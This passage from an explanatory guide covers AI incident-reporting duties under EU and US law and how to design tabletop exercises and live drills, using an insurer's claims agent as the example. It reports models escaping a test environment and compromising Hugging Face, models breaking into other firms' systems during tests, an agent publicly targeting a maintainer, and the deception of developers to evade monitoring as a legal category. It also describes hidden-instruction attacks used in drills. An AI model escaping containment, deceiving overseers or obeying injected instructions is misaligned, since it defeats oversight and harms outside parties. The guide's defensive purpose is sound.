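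Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risk. The provider must collect and analyse performance data and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Because deployers hold much of this data, Article 26(5) requires them to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use and to pass on relevant information. A bank or insurer fulfils the monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules in EU financial law.

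If a deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, the deployer takes over the provider's duty to report.

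Under Article 25, a deployer can unintentionally become the provider of a high-risk system by putting a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. Setting life insurance premiums for individuals is such a use, so an insurer that prompted a general chatbot to do this would have to run the Article 72 monitoring itself.

The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July, replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The plan is still compulsory, but the stated reason for the change is to let providers fit it to their own organisation.

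### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report every "serious incident" to the authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms the Act lists. The deadlines below come from the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*.

| Event | Latest date for the report |
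|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| "Widespread infringement", a breach of EU law protecting individuals that affects people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment | 15 days |
| Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

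These are maximum periods, and the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The period runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a deployer learns of a serious injury on 1 March and tells the provider on 11 March, the provider may therefore have only five days left. The provider may submit an incomplete report first, followed by a complete one.

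After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The copies that the insurer's engineer makes before containment help preserve evidence of the cause. Once informed, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

Under Article 73, providers of stand-alone high-risk systems who already report under equivalent EU rules, and makers of medical devices, have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. A provider that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model usually reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

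Most of the difficulty lies in the definition of a serious incident. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of its undefined or vague terms, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) also finds that the threshold for seriousness is hard to apply uniformly. The Commission was supposed to publish guidance by 2 August 2025, but released a draft and a reporting template on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026, so a provider has to write its own working definition of "serious harm" and record its reasons.

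### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's third chapter. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The deployer's duties under Article 26(5) apply from the same dates because the article is in Section 3.

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. As worded, they have applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives. But Section 1 contains the rules that make a system "high-risk", and until those rules apply it is hard to see which systems Articles 72 and 73 could cover. The provider's duties therefore probably start in practice when the classification rules apply. The new date for the monitoring guidance, three months before December 2027, fits this reading. The text does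 not settle the question, though, and a provider whose system had contributed to a death would be unwise to rely on this reading as a reason not to report it.

High-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the Act unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption may not last long for systems built on language models, since providers often replace their models and a replacement may count as a significant change. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

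### General-purpose models

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, which the Omnibus did not postpone. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal, requires these providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

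The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The draft guidance on Article 73 (European Commission, 2025) does not cover these models, but the Commission has published a separate reporting template for them. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies under both regimes to align their reporting processes where they can.

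In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told both the public and the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider this incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. One reason for concern is that the definition of a reportable incident refers to harm, so an escape that staff stopped just in time might not meet it.

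The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

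### California, New York and US federal agencies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Organisations that only use such a model have no duty to report. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and its full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

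| Event | Harm that must have occurred |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" becomes real, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Harm resulting from that risk |
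| The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased |

The developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. All frontier developers have a duty to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to do so.

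Secondary accounts of SB 53 differ because the statute defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition for reporting, in the Business and Professions Code, counts stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured. The definition for whistleblower protections, in the Labor Code, also counts damage to property. Gomez, Harré and colleagues cite the Labor Code version when they discuss reporting in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). A developer that relied on their account would wrongly think it had to report a theft of weights that caused only financial loss.

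New York's RAISE Act originally tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final, amended Act uses California's definition instead. New York gives developers less time than California to report an incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

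In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring with periodic human review, trained staff, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum relies on these internal controls and sets no deadline in days for reporting a fault to an outside authority. If a federal flood-insurance office used the insurer's model to decide claims, it would probably have to monitor the model and offer appeals, but the memorandum would not require it to file an incident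 report if it discovered 720 wrong refusals.

### Measurable thresholds in EU financial rules

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, most insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers failures of information technology in general, and its detailed rules use numbers that a firm can check during an incident. The thresholds that Gomez and colleagues cite are:

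| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| People affected | More than 10% of the service's users, or 100,000 clients |
| Duration | More than 24 hours |
| Spread | Two or more EU member states |
| Cost | More than 100,000 euros |

An incident counts as major if it affects a critical service and either crosses at least two of the thresholds or involves a malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss. The firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the fuller one.

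DORA also requires firms to assess incidents together if they have the same apparent root cause and occur at least twice in six months. Suppose the same faulty software disrupts an insurer's claims service three times, each time affecting a different 4% of its clients and costing 40,000 euros. No single disruption crosses a threshold, but together they affect 12% of clients and cost 120,000 euros, so the insurer has to report them.

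Numerical thresholds like these are easier to apply than "serious harm", and two firms with the same facts should reach the same answer. But they measure an incident's scale better than its severity. A fault that ruins three customers may cross none of the thresholds, while a day-long outage that annoys a tenth of a firm's customers will probably cross two.

### A stress test of escalation criteria

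Gomez and colleagues tested whether criteria for escalating AI incidents identify the incidents they are meant to. They drew up eight criteria based on AI laws and on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, arranged them as a flowchart, and applied them to ten incidents.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the event? |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude this field, as it often does military use? |
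| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the event share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assess them as one. |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")? |
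| 6. Spread | Does containment need more than one country? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape expose a weakness that other systems or countries share? |

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means that countries should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that the incident needs no international response. For each incident, the assessors asked which criterion would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

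| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate |
| The AI-agent platform Moltbook exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
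| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI did not tell the police about the account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded campaigns of AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
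| A network of over 280 websites planted Russian propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

Five incidents escalated, two led to an alert, and three were outside the framework or did not meet its criteria. The framework worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage campaign.

An event marked "discard" may still have involved serious harm. Eight people died at Tumbler Ridge. AI was a possible means of detecting the attacker, but the assessors did not consider it a cause of the attack. An organisation that applied the first criterion internally would therefore discard failures in its own handling of alerts.

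Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often such criteria fail, especially since the researchers chose them to cover particular risks. They also overlap, because the planted-propaganda case is part of the Russian influence campaign. The framework's designers applied it themselves, with no independent standard for the right result, and acknowledge that others might judge the cases differently. For example, the Grok images and the psychological harm each scored 3 in several categories of the written severity scale but reached 4 in none, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. The assessors still rated both as severe enough to escalate once they had grouped the individual cases. Gomez and colleagues suggest exercises with a wider range of participants to check such judgements.

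### Four faults in the design of reporting rules

The researchers tested their own framework, not the AI Act or SB 53. They criticise those laws by comparing the legal texts, as they stood in April 2026, with the problems that came up in the test.

Gomez and colleagues first object that SB 53 and the AI Act require reports only after harm is confirmed. A provider may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but never learn what that person did next. They would require a report before any harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the warning sign and the result. The World Health Organization's rules already work this way for smallpox, since a country must report even a single case. Only SB 53's clause on deception clearly applies without harm, although the AI Act's fundamental-rights category is a partial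 exception.

Judging incidents one at a time hides harms that accumulate. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. An assessor might rate each image 2 or 3 for severity, but the millions together would deserve a 4 or 5. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents up, whereas DORA groups incidents by cause.

Some thresholds are also impossible to measure in practice. To use the AI Act's fundamental-rights category as a trigger, a provider would have to list the relevant obligations, decide what would infringe each one and find signs of infringement in its own data. SB 53's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion are precise but very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but stays below both figures. The example is sound,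 but they overstate how widely the figures apply. Only one of SB 53's four kinds of incident uses them, and one death is enough if a developer loses control of its model.

Finally, the rules treat continuing harms as if they were single events. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15%, or more than a million people, show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Such conditions have no single starting date and no end. A trigger based on the presence of harm would either never go off or stay on permanently, so that people ignored it. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance instead, and reporting when the rate, severity or distribution of the harm changes abnormally.

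Such a tolerance needs agreed categories and continuous measurement, and neither exists yet. Anthropic found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the Claude interactions it studied, but this is a different concept from the signs that OpenAI counted, so nobody can combine the two companies' figures. The tolerance also needs a fixed ceiling, because with a trigger based only on change, if 500,000 people a week became the accepted baseline, a company could cause that much harm indefinitely without reporting it.

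### The argument over near misses

Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires organisations to report near misses. In aviation, authorities investigate near misses under a no-blame principle, and under international banking rules, banks use them as data for managing risk.

The case for wider reporting is strongest when many organisations depend on the same provider. Suppose 30 insurers receive the same faulty update, and claims handlers at each one catch three strange refusals before the letters go out. Each insurer corrects what look like three minor mistakes. An authority that received all 90 reports on the same day would see a common cause and could warn another insurer that had not noticed the fault. Providers may already see some of these patterns but, according to Gomez and colleagues, have the least incentive to report them.

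The main objection to near-miss reporting is the volume of reports. If 1,000 companies each reported five near misses a day, an authority that spent ten minutes on each report would need more than 100 full-time staff just to read them. Serious warnings could be lost among trivial ones. The work of writing reports would burden small firms most, and the companies that look hardest for faults might file the most reports.

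Legal exposure may also discourage honest reporting, because a frank description of a near miss could later help a claimant prove that the company knew of a weakness. Lawmakers can reduce this fear. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and act legal notes that the Commission does not treat a report about a general-purpose model as an admission of wrongdoing. But neither rule stops an authority from acting on what it learns, and the California rule allows officials to share reports with other government bodies.

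These objections are strong against a duty to report every near miss but much weaker against a narrow one. A law could require immediate reports for a short list of dangerous events, such as an agent escaping its test environment, and monthly counts by cause for the rest. Software could compare the counts across companies so that staff read only the unusual ones. Nobody has yet tried this for AI on a large scale, so its cost and its value as a warning are uncertain.

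### The burst-pipe fault under these rules

Suppose the burst-pipe fault happens in late 2028, when all the postponed parts of the AI Act apply, and the insurer takes ten days to stop it. By then the model has wrongly refused 720 home insurance claims.

| Rule | Does a duty arise? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 26(5), 72 and 73 | Probably not | The high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, not claims on home policies |
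| AI Act, Article 55 | Not for the insurer | The duty belongs to the model's provider, and the refusals are unlikely to count as a serious incident |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | The insurer did not train a frontier model, and the fault is not a critical safety incident |
| M-25-21 | No | The insurer is not a US federal agency |
| DORA | Possibly | The fault crosses one threshold and may cross a second |
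| EU data protection law, breach notice | No | The insurer did not lose or disclose anyone's data |

DORA comes closest to requiring a report, and whether it does depends on the cost of the fault. The fault crossed one threshold by lasting more than 24 hours, but it affected under 1% of the roughly 100,000 claims in those ten days. Compensation and extra staff time count towards the cost, but the claims themselves do not, because the insurer owed that money anyway. If the cost averages more than 139 euros per household, the total passes 100,000 euros and the fault crosses a second threshold. If the insurer had diverted the claims on the first evening, the fault would have crossed neither threshold.

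Even then, DORA applies only if the fault is an "ICT-related incident", an event that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems, including the integrity of data. A lawyer could argue that recording a burst pipe as a flood meets this definition because it corrupts the claim data, or that it doesn't because the systems worked as designed and the model gave a bad answer. The compliance officer should ask the financial regulator about this before an incident, because the four-hour deadline leaves too little time to settle it afterwards.

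The insurer still owes the households money under their policies, and national insurance law may require it to correct the decisions and handle complaints within a set time. If software refused a claim without human involvement, EU data protection law may also entitle the customer to a human review of the decision.

The duty to report can be clearer for a much smaller fault. If the insurer's agent sends one customer's medical report to another, the insurer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the customer concerned. The compliance officer therefore needs to see every confirmed fault, however small, and should record which rules apply, when each deadline expires and, if there is no duty to report, why.

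## Crisis simulations and live drills

The insurer now has escalation triggers, a containment plan and a list of legal deadlines, but its staff have never used them under pressure. The chief operating officer is supposed to answer within an hour, and the engineer is supposed to be able to divert claims in minutes. Exercises are a fairly cheap way to test both.

### Red-teaming, tabletop exercises and live drills

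Carnegie Mellon University (2026) defines red-teaming as a structured approach in which a group takes an adversary's view of a system to learn how someone could attack it. Brennen uses the term more broadly for any time-limited evaluation of an AI system's risks. In both senses, red-teaming tests the system rather than the people who run it.

| Activity | What it tests | Example at the insurer | What it leaves untested |
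|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | The AI system | Testers hide instructions in claim letters and see whether the agent obeys | Whether staff would notice a real attack |
| Tabletop exercise | Decisions and authority | Six managers spend an hour on an invented privacy leak | Whether the alerts, telephones and switches work |
| Live drill | Detection and response together | A tester plants 30 wrong refusals in the review queue | Faults unlike the planted ones |

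The terms vary between fields. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri et al., 2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses "drill" for a test of one part of a response plan, such as the reaction to a phishing email. It allows four to eight weeks to plan a tabletop exercise and 16 to 32 weeks to plan a drill, although a drill lasts only an hour or two. Elsewhere it gives six months as the minimum for any discussion-based exercise. It is mainly for planners of national and sector-wide exercises, so a single company should need less time.

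The insurer should start with a tabletop exercise. An hour's conversation is enough to find out whether anyone knows who may order a shutdown, and there is little point in timing one until somebody does.

### Designing a tabletop exercise

An exercise needs an objective that participants could fail to meet and that an observer can check afterwards, such as "Decide within an hour of a credible complaint whether tonight's letters go out". "Raise awareness of AI risk" is no use as an objective because any meeting would achieve it.

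Participants should be the people who would make decisions in a real incident. The Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), a government guide for businesses, recommends three to five people, including the facilitator. But the insurer needs six: the monitoring analyst, the engineer, the head of claims, the compliance officer, the contract manager and the chief operating officer. It also needs a facilitator and two observers from outside the claims department. A second session should use the deputies, since a real fault may occur when the usual participants are on leave, for example in August.

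The scenario has to fit the organisation. Parenthoën, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training*, describe 28 cyberattack exercises with small French organisations, including town councils, hospitals, care homes and fire services. They interviewed each organisation beforehand and built the scenario around an event it dreaded. They also followed the theatre rule known as Chekhov's gun, that every object on stage must later serve a purpose, because irrelevant documents used up participants' attention. The rule suits beginners, but an exercise meant to test triage should contain a false lead or two, because much of the work in a real incident is deciding what to ignore.

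Facilitators introduce new information through injects. Parenthoën and colleagues use some to guide participants towards a task and others to distract them or put them under time pressure, and warn that too many will overload people. Their facilitators choose the next inject according to how the group is doing. If participants miss a faint clue, they get a plainer one, and if they are still stuck when the problem is obvious, the facilitators stop for up to 15 minutes to explain how to tackle it. The Australian guide instead tells facilitators to use the injects as written. Adapting them probably teaches more, but makes it impossible to compare performance from year to year. The insurer could adapt the injects for newcomers and keep them fixed when it wants to measure progress.

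Each inject should force a named person to make a decision. Otherwise, participants tend to describe in general terms what the organisation would do. In the Australian guide, the facilitator responds to "We would check the policy" by asking which policy, who owns it and where the organisation keeps it.

Observers should record actions and times, not impressions. PERCY, the scoring framework that Parenthoën and colleagues are developing, lists actions an observer can see, such as estimating the severity of the incident or asking someone to preserve evidence. The researchers still have to check whether experts accept the list, whether different observers give the same scores and whether the scores separate experts from beginners.

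Getting observers to agree is difficult. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026), three people classified emails from student exercises by the kind of thinking each email required. Even with a written codebook, agreement (kappa) between each pair was between 0.56 and 0.68. Observers are much less likely to disagree about "Did anyone hold the letters, and at what time?" than about "Was the response well coordinated?"

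The review should follow on the same day, while people remember why they hesitated. The Australian guide makes the session explicitly blame-free and aims to identify up to three governance problems and one to three actions that the organisation could realistically make progress on within a few months. Staff would probably finish fewer actions if the review produced twenty. Each action needs an owner, a date and a way of checking that it worked.

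### A 60-minute script for the insurer

In this script, the insurer's agent sends customers the wrong documents. In the first five minutes, the facilitator briefs participants that it is an ordinary Tuesday and that the agent has written 6,000 letters, which will go out at 18:00. Participants see each inject only at its scheduled time.

| Minute | Inject and decision | Good response | Poor response |
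|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9:00. Three customers complain that their letters make no sense. Every chart is within its limits. Is this one problem or three? | The analyst opens one record, asks for all three letters and checks whether the same tool or version produced them | Staff wait for a chart to move, or apologise to each customer and close the complaints |
| 12 | 10:00. One letter contains a paragraph about someone else's kitchen fire. Another turns out to be correct. Do tonight's letters go out? | The head of claims holds all of them, and the engineer copies the logs before changing anything | The group debates the cause, or nobody knows who may hold the letters |
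| 20 | 10:30. The provider replies that its service is healthy and no other customer has complained. Does the hold stay? | It stays. The contract manager sends the request numbers and asks which version handled them, while the engineer checks the insurer's own software | The group takes the reply as proof and releases the letters, or argues about the contract |
| 28 | 11:30. The third letter arrives, with another customer's medical report attached. Who must know, and by when? | The record goes straight to the chief operating officer and the compliance officer, who works out when the 72-hour deadline expires | The group waits for a full count of cases before telling anyone |
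| 36 | 14:00. A journalist has a photograph of the medical report and will publish at 15:00. What does the insurer say? | One spokesperson confirms the fault and the hold but guesses no numbers, and someone first calls the customer whose report it was | Two people give different answers, or someone calls it an isolated case |
| 43 | 16:00. The engineer finds that Friday's update to the insurer's own document software mixed up attachments, and reverses it. The sales team wants the letters sent tonight. Does the hold end? | Only after tests on the known failures and a check of the waiting letters. Handlers also search the letters sent since Friday | The group releases all 6,000 because it knows the cause, and forgets the ones already sent |

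The last ten minutes are for the review and for assigning fixes.

The 72 hours for telling the data protection authority start when the insurer becomes aware of the leak. The paragraph about the kitchen fire showed at 10:00 that one customer's details had reached another, so the deadline is Friday at 10:00. A compliance officer who counts from 11:30, when the medical report arrived, may file 90 minutes late.

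In this version, the provider is telling the truth. The group cannot know that at 10:30, so a good response neither accepts nor rejects the denial. The provider should be at fault in the next version, or staff will remember the first exercise and look only at their own software.

Every response to the last inject has a drawback. Checking 6,000 letters at one minute each takes 100 hours, so all 50 handlers could just finish by 18:00 if they stopped working on claims. The group could reasonably do that, or send the letters that have no attachments first and delay the rest. Observers should record whether the group recognised the trade-off and made a decision, not which option it chose.

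The observers' sheet could have eight yes-or-no items: whether the group named one owner for the record, copied logs before any change, held letters, sent request numbers to the provider, told the compliance officer, wrote down the deadline, used one spokesperson, and ran tests before release. A group that does six of these has two gaps to close, but its score of 75% is not its chance of handling a real leak well.

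The cybersecurity training organisation SANS suggests questions that would make good injects for later sessions, such as what happens if the model provider refuses to process the insurer's files during an incident, or if a supplier's internal test breaks into the insurer's systems. SANS also asks whether an organisation has rehearsed two serious incidents in the same week. Such a rehearsal would show whether one compliance officer is enough.

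### What existing programmes offer

Three programmes with published material differ widely in what they are for.

| Programme | Purpose | Length | Participants | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's "Test your scenario", January 2026 | Find gaps in how an organisation governs everyday AI tools | 60 minutes | 3 to 5 staff, executives or board members | A facilitator's guide and three scenarios |
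| In-Q-Tel's tabletop exercises | Practise decisions about a failing AI system | 60 minutes | People playing roles in a fictional deployment | A response guidebook, issued in 2024 |
| Two exercises by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, 2024 | Improve cooperation after a security incident | Four hours for the first | More than 50 experts at the first; AI companies and infrastructure operators at the second | A playbook for sharing information |

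The Australian scenarios concern a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and a grant application containing inaccurate claims and citations from a language model. Participants need no technical knowledge, and the facilitator steers them away from discussing how the AI works. This makes the exercise easy to run and keeps attention on who is accountable. It also means a group could finish satisfied with its plan to switch off the chatbot without finding out whether the switch works.

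In-Q-Tel's scenario is harder. A data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The officials cannot trust the tool's answer, but they still have to judge the video. The insurer faces a milder version of this problem whenever it doubts its model and has 10,000 claims waiting.

CISA's first AI incident exercise, in June 2024, simulated a cyberattack on an AI-enabled system. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, it covered incidents that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of such a system, or of information stored on it, and are serious enough to disrupt its behaviour. Participants included Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that government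 and companies learned whom to contact on the other side, which was a modest lesson but the main practical one. A company can find out whom to contact at its suppliers by calling the night-time number in each contract.

In *Thoughts*, a blog post about the exercise, Lucas praises how CISA ran it but argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem. An organisation should first work out which facts it lacks and who has them. The insurer, for example, might need to know the time of the provider's last update, which a contract can require the provider to share.

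According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second exercise tested a draft playbook. According to Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises*, the final version was expected by the end of 2024, and CISA published it in January 2025. The playbook is voluntary and sets out what companies can usefully report about an incident and what CISA will do with the information. It was sensible to test the draft on people who would use it. But the playbook deals with security, so it probably wouldn't cover the burst-pipe fault, which involves no intruder or stolen data.

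Exercises about AI failures without an attacker remain uncommon, although the Australian programme is a clear example from 2026. Some other exercises concern governments more than deployers. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the think tank IST, describes an exercise that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and later added signs of foreign interference. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, participants play senior US security officials who must recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI.

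In finance, attention has gone mainly to attacks. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, reports that G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises in October, and EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) adds that officials had set no date. Mills (2026), in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, reports that large US banks are also preparing for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe, with plans to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating. Mills notes that financial firms are required to plan for such scenarios.

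Mills mentions the possibility that customers' AI agents could start a bank run without any attacker, by moving cash to accounts with higher interest. The Bank of England similarly worries that trading agents could all react to a shock in the same way. It may choose AI turmoil as the scenario for its next test of the whole financial system, but had not decided by late October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

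### Five live drills

A tabletop exercise would have shown that the insurer planned to hold the letters, but only a live drill can test the hold button and show that it affects new letters and not those already in the printing queue.

| Drill | What the testers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Known bad outputs | Add wrong recommendations to the handlers' review queue | The share that handlers catch |
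| Supplier outage | Block the connection to the provider for some claims | Time until the fallback takes over, and the number of claims left waiting |
| Stale data feed | Give a test copy yesterday's policy records | Whether a check or a person notices |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Have the chief operating officer order a stop at a time the engineer does not know | Time from the order to the last action, and the number of unfinished tasks |
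| Authorised attack | Send a test copy letters with hidden instructions | Whether the agent obeys, whether an alert follows and what staff do |

Airports have long used the first method. Software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags, and the airport records which weapons the screeners spot. The claims planted at the insurer should use made-up customers and ordinary-looking files. A tester might add three a day for ten working days, because staff would soon notice the drill if all 30 arrived in one morning.

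The insurer has to choose how many claims the outage drill will affect. Since the fallback can process only 6,000 claims a day, a half-day outage for all claims would leave about 2,000 customers waiting, and handlers would need another full day to catch up. If the engineer blocks only a tenth of the claims, about 500 go to the fallback in half a day, which is well within its capacity. The smaller drill tests whether the routing works, but not whether the handlers could cope with a real outage.

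The stale-data drill tests for a fault that output charts may miss. Suppose 50 of the day's claims depend on policy changes made since yesterday. Even if the old records turned all 50 into refusals, total refusals would rise only from 1,000 to 1,050. That total has a standard deviation of 30 from chance alone, so a three-sigma chart would not flag the increase. A simple check on the age of the newest record would raise an alert within hours. Discovering that nobody has built this check would be enough to justify the drill.

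Shutdowns need rehearsal because an untested switch may fail, as OpenAI's reportedly did in September 2026. Many organisations have no switch to test. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, describes a Wolters Kluwer study that found most banks unprepared to stop or report an AI model that runs out of control. The insurer can first stop a test copy, then stop the agent for one type of claim, then stop it completely at a quiet hour with handlers available. After each drill, staff should look for tasks left unfinished, such as a letter promising a payment that the agent never made.

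An authorised attack combines red-teaming with a drill, because the analyst on duty does not know it is coming. The testers need written permission that names the systems, dates and methods, and the provider should know about the test, since it may otherwise suspend the insurer's account. The test copy should contain invented data and have no working bank credentials or internet access. Someone has to verify that it has no internet access by trying to connect from inside the copy. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran cybersecurity tests in which models got into other organisations' real systems.

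### Keeping customers unharmed

Before any drill in the live service, the insurer should decide how many customers the drill could affect and confirm that the fallback can handle them. The drill should leave out urgent claims, such as those from families without heating. One person, the controller, watches the drill and can end it with a single message. The software also ends it at a fixed time in case the controller cannot.

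Planted claims need a hidden mark that makes the payment and letter software reject them, so that a missed fault never results in a real payment or letter. The controller counts the planted claims at the end, and the drill isn't over until all of them are accounted for. The monitoring software also has to leave them out of its figures, because enough planted errors would trigger the control chart and start a false emergency.

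Staff need a phrase that means "this is real", because people who suspect a drill may respond slowly to a real fault. Any real serious alert ends the exercise. Drill messages meant for outsiders should go to a test address, or the authority may receive a notice about a simulated leak. The controller should cancel the drill if a hailstorm, a staff shortage or a real incident has used up the spare capacity.

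Organisations should not discipline handlers for missing a planted fault. If they do, handlers will start looking for planted claims, perhaps by warning one another about unfamiliar names, and the catch rate will measure how well they spot planted claims.

### What a drill can prove

Suppose handlers catch all 30 planted faults. Their true miss rate could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If they miss a share p of such faults, and each catch is independent, the probability of catching all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit for p with 95% confidence:

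p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 30, the limit is 9.5%, and the approximation 3/n gives 10%. The table also shows the limit if handlers miss one.

| Faults planted | Upper limit if handlers catch all | Upper limit if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
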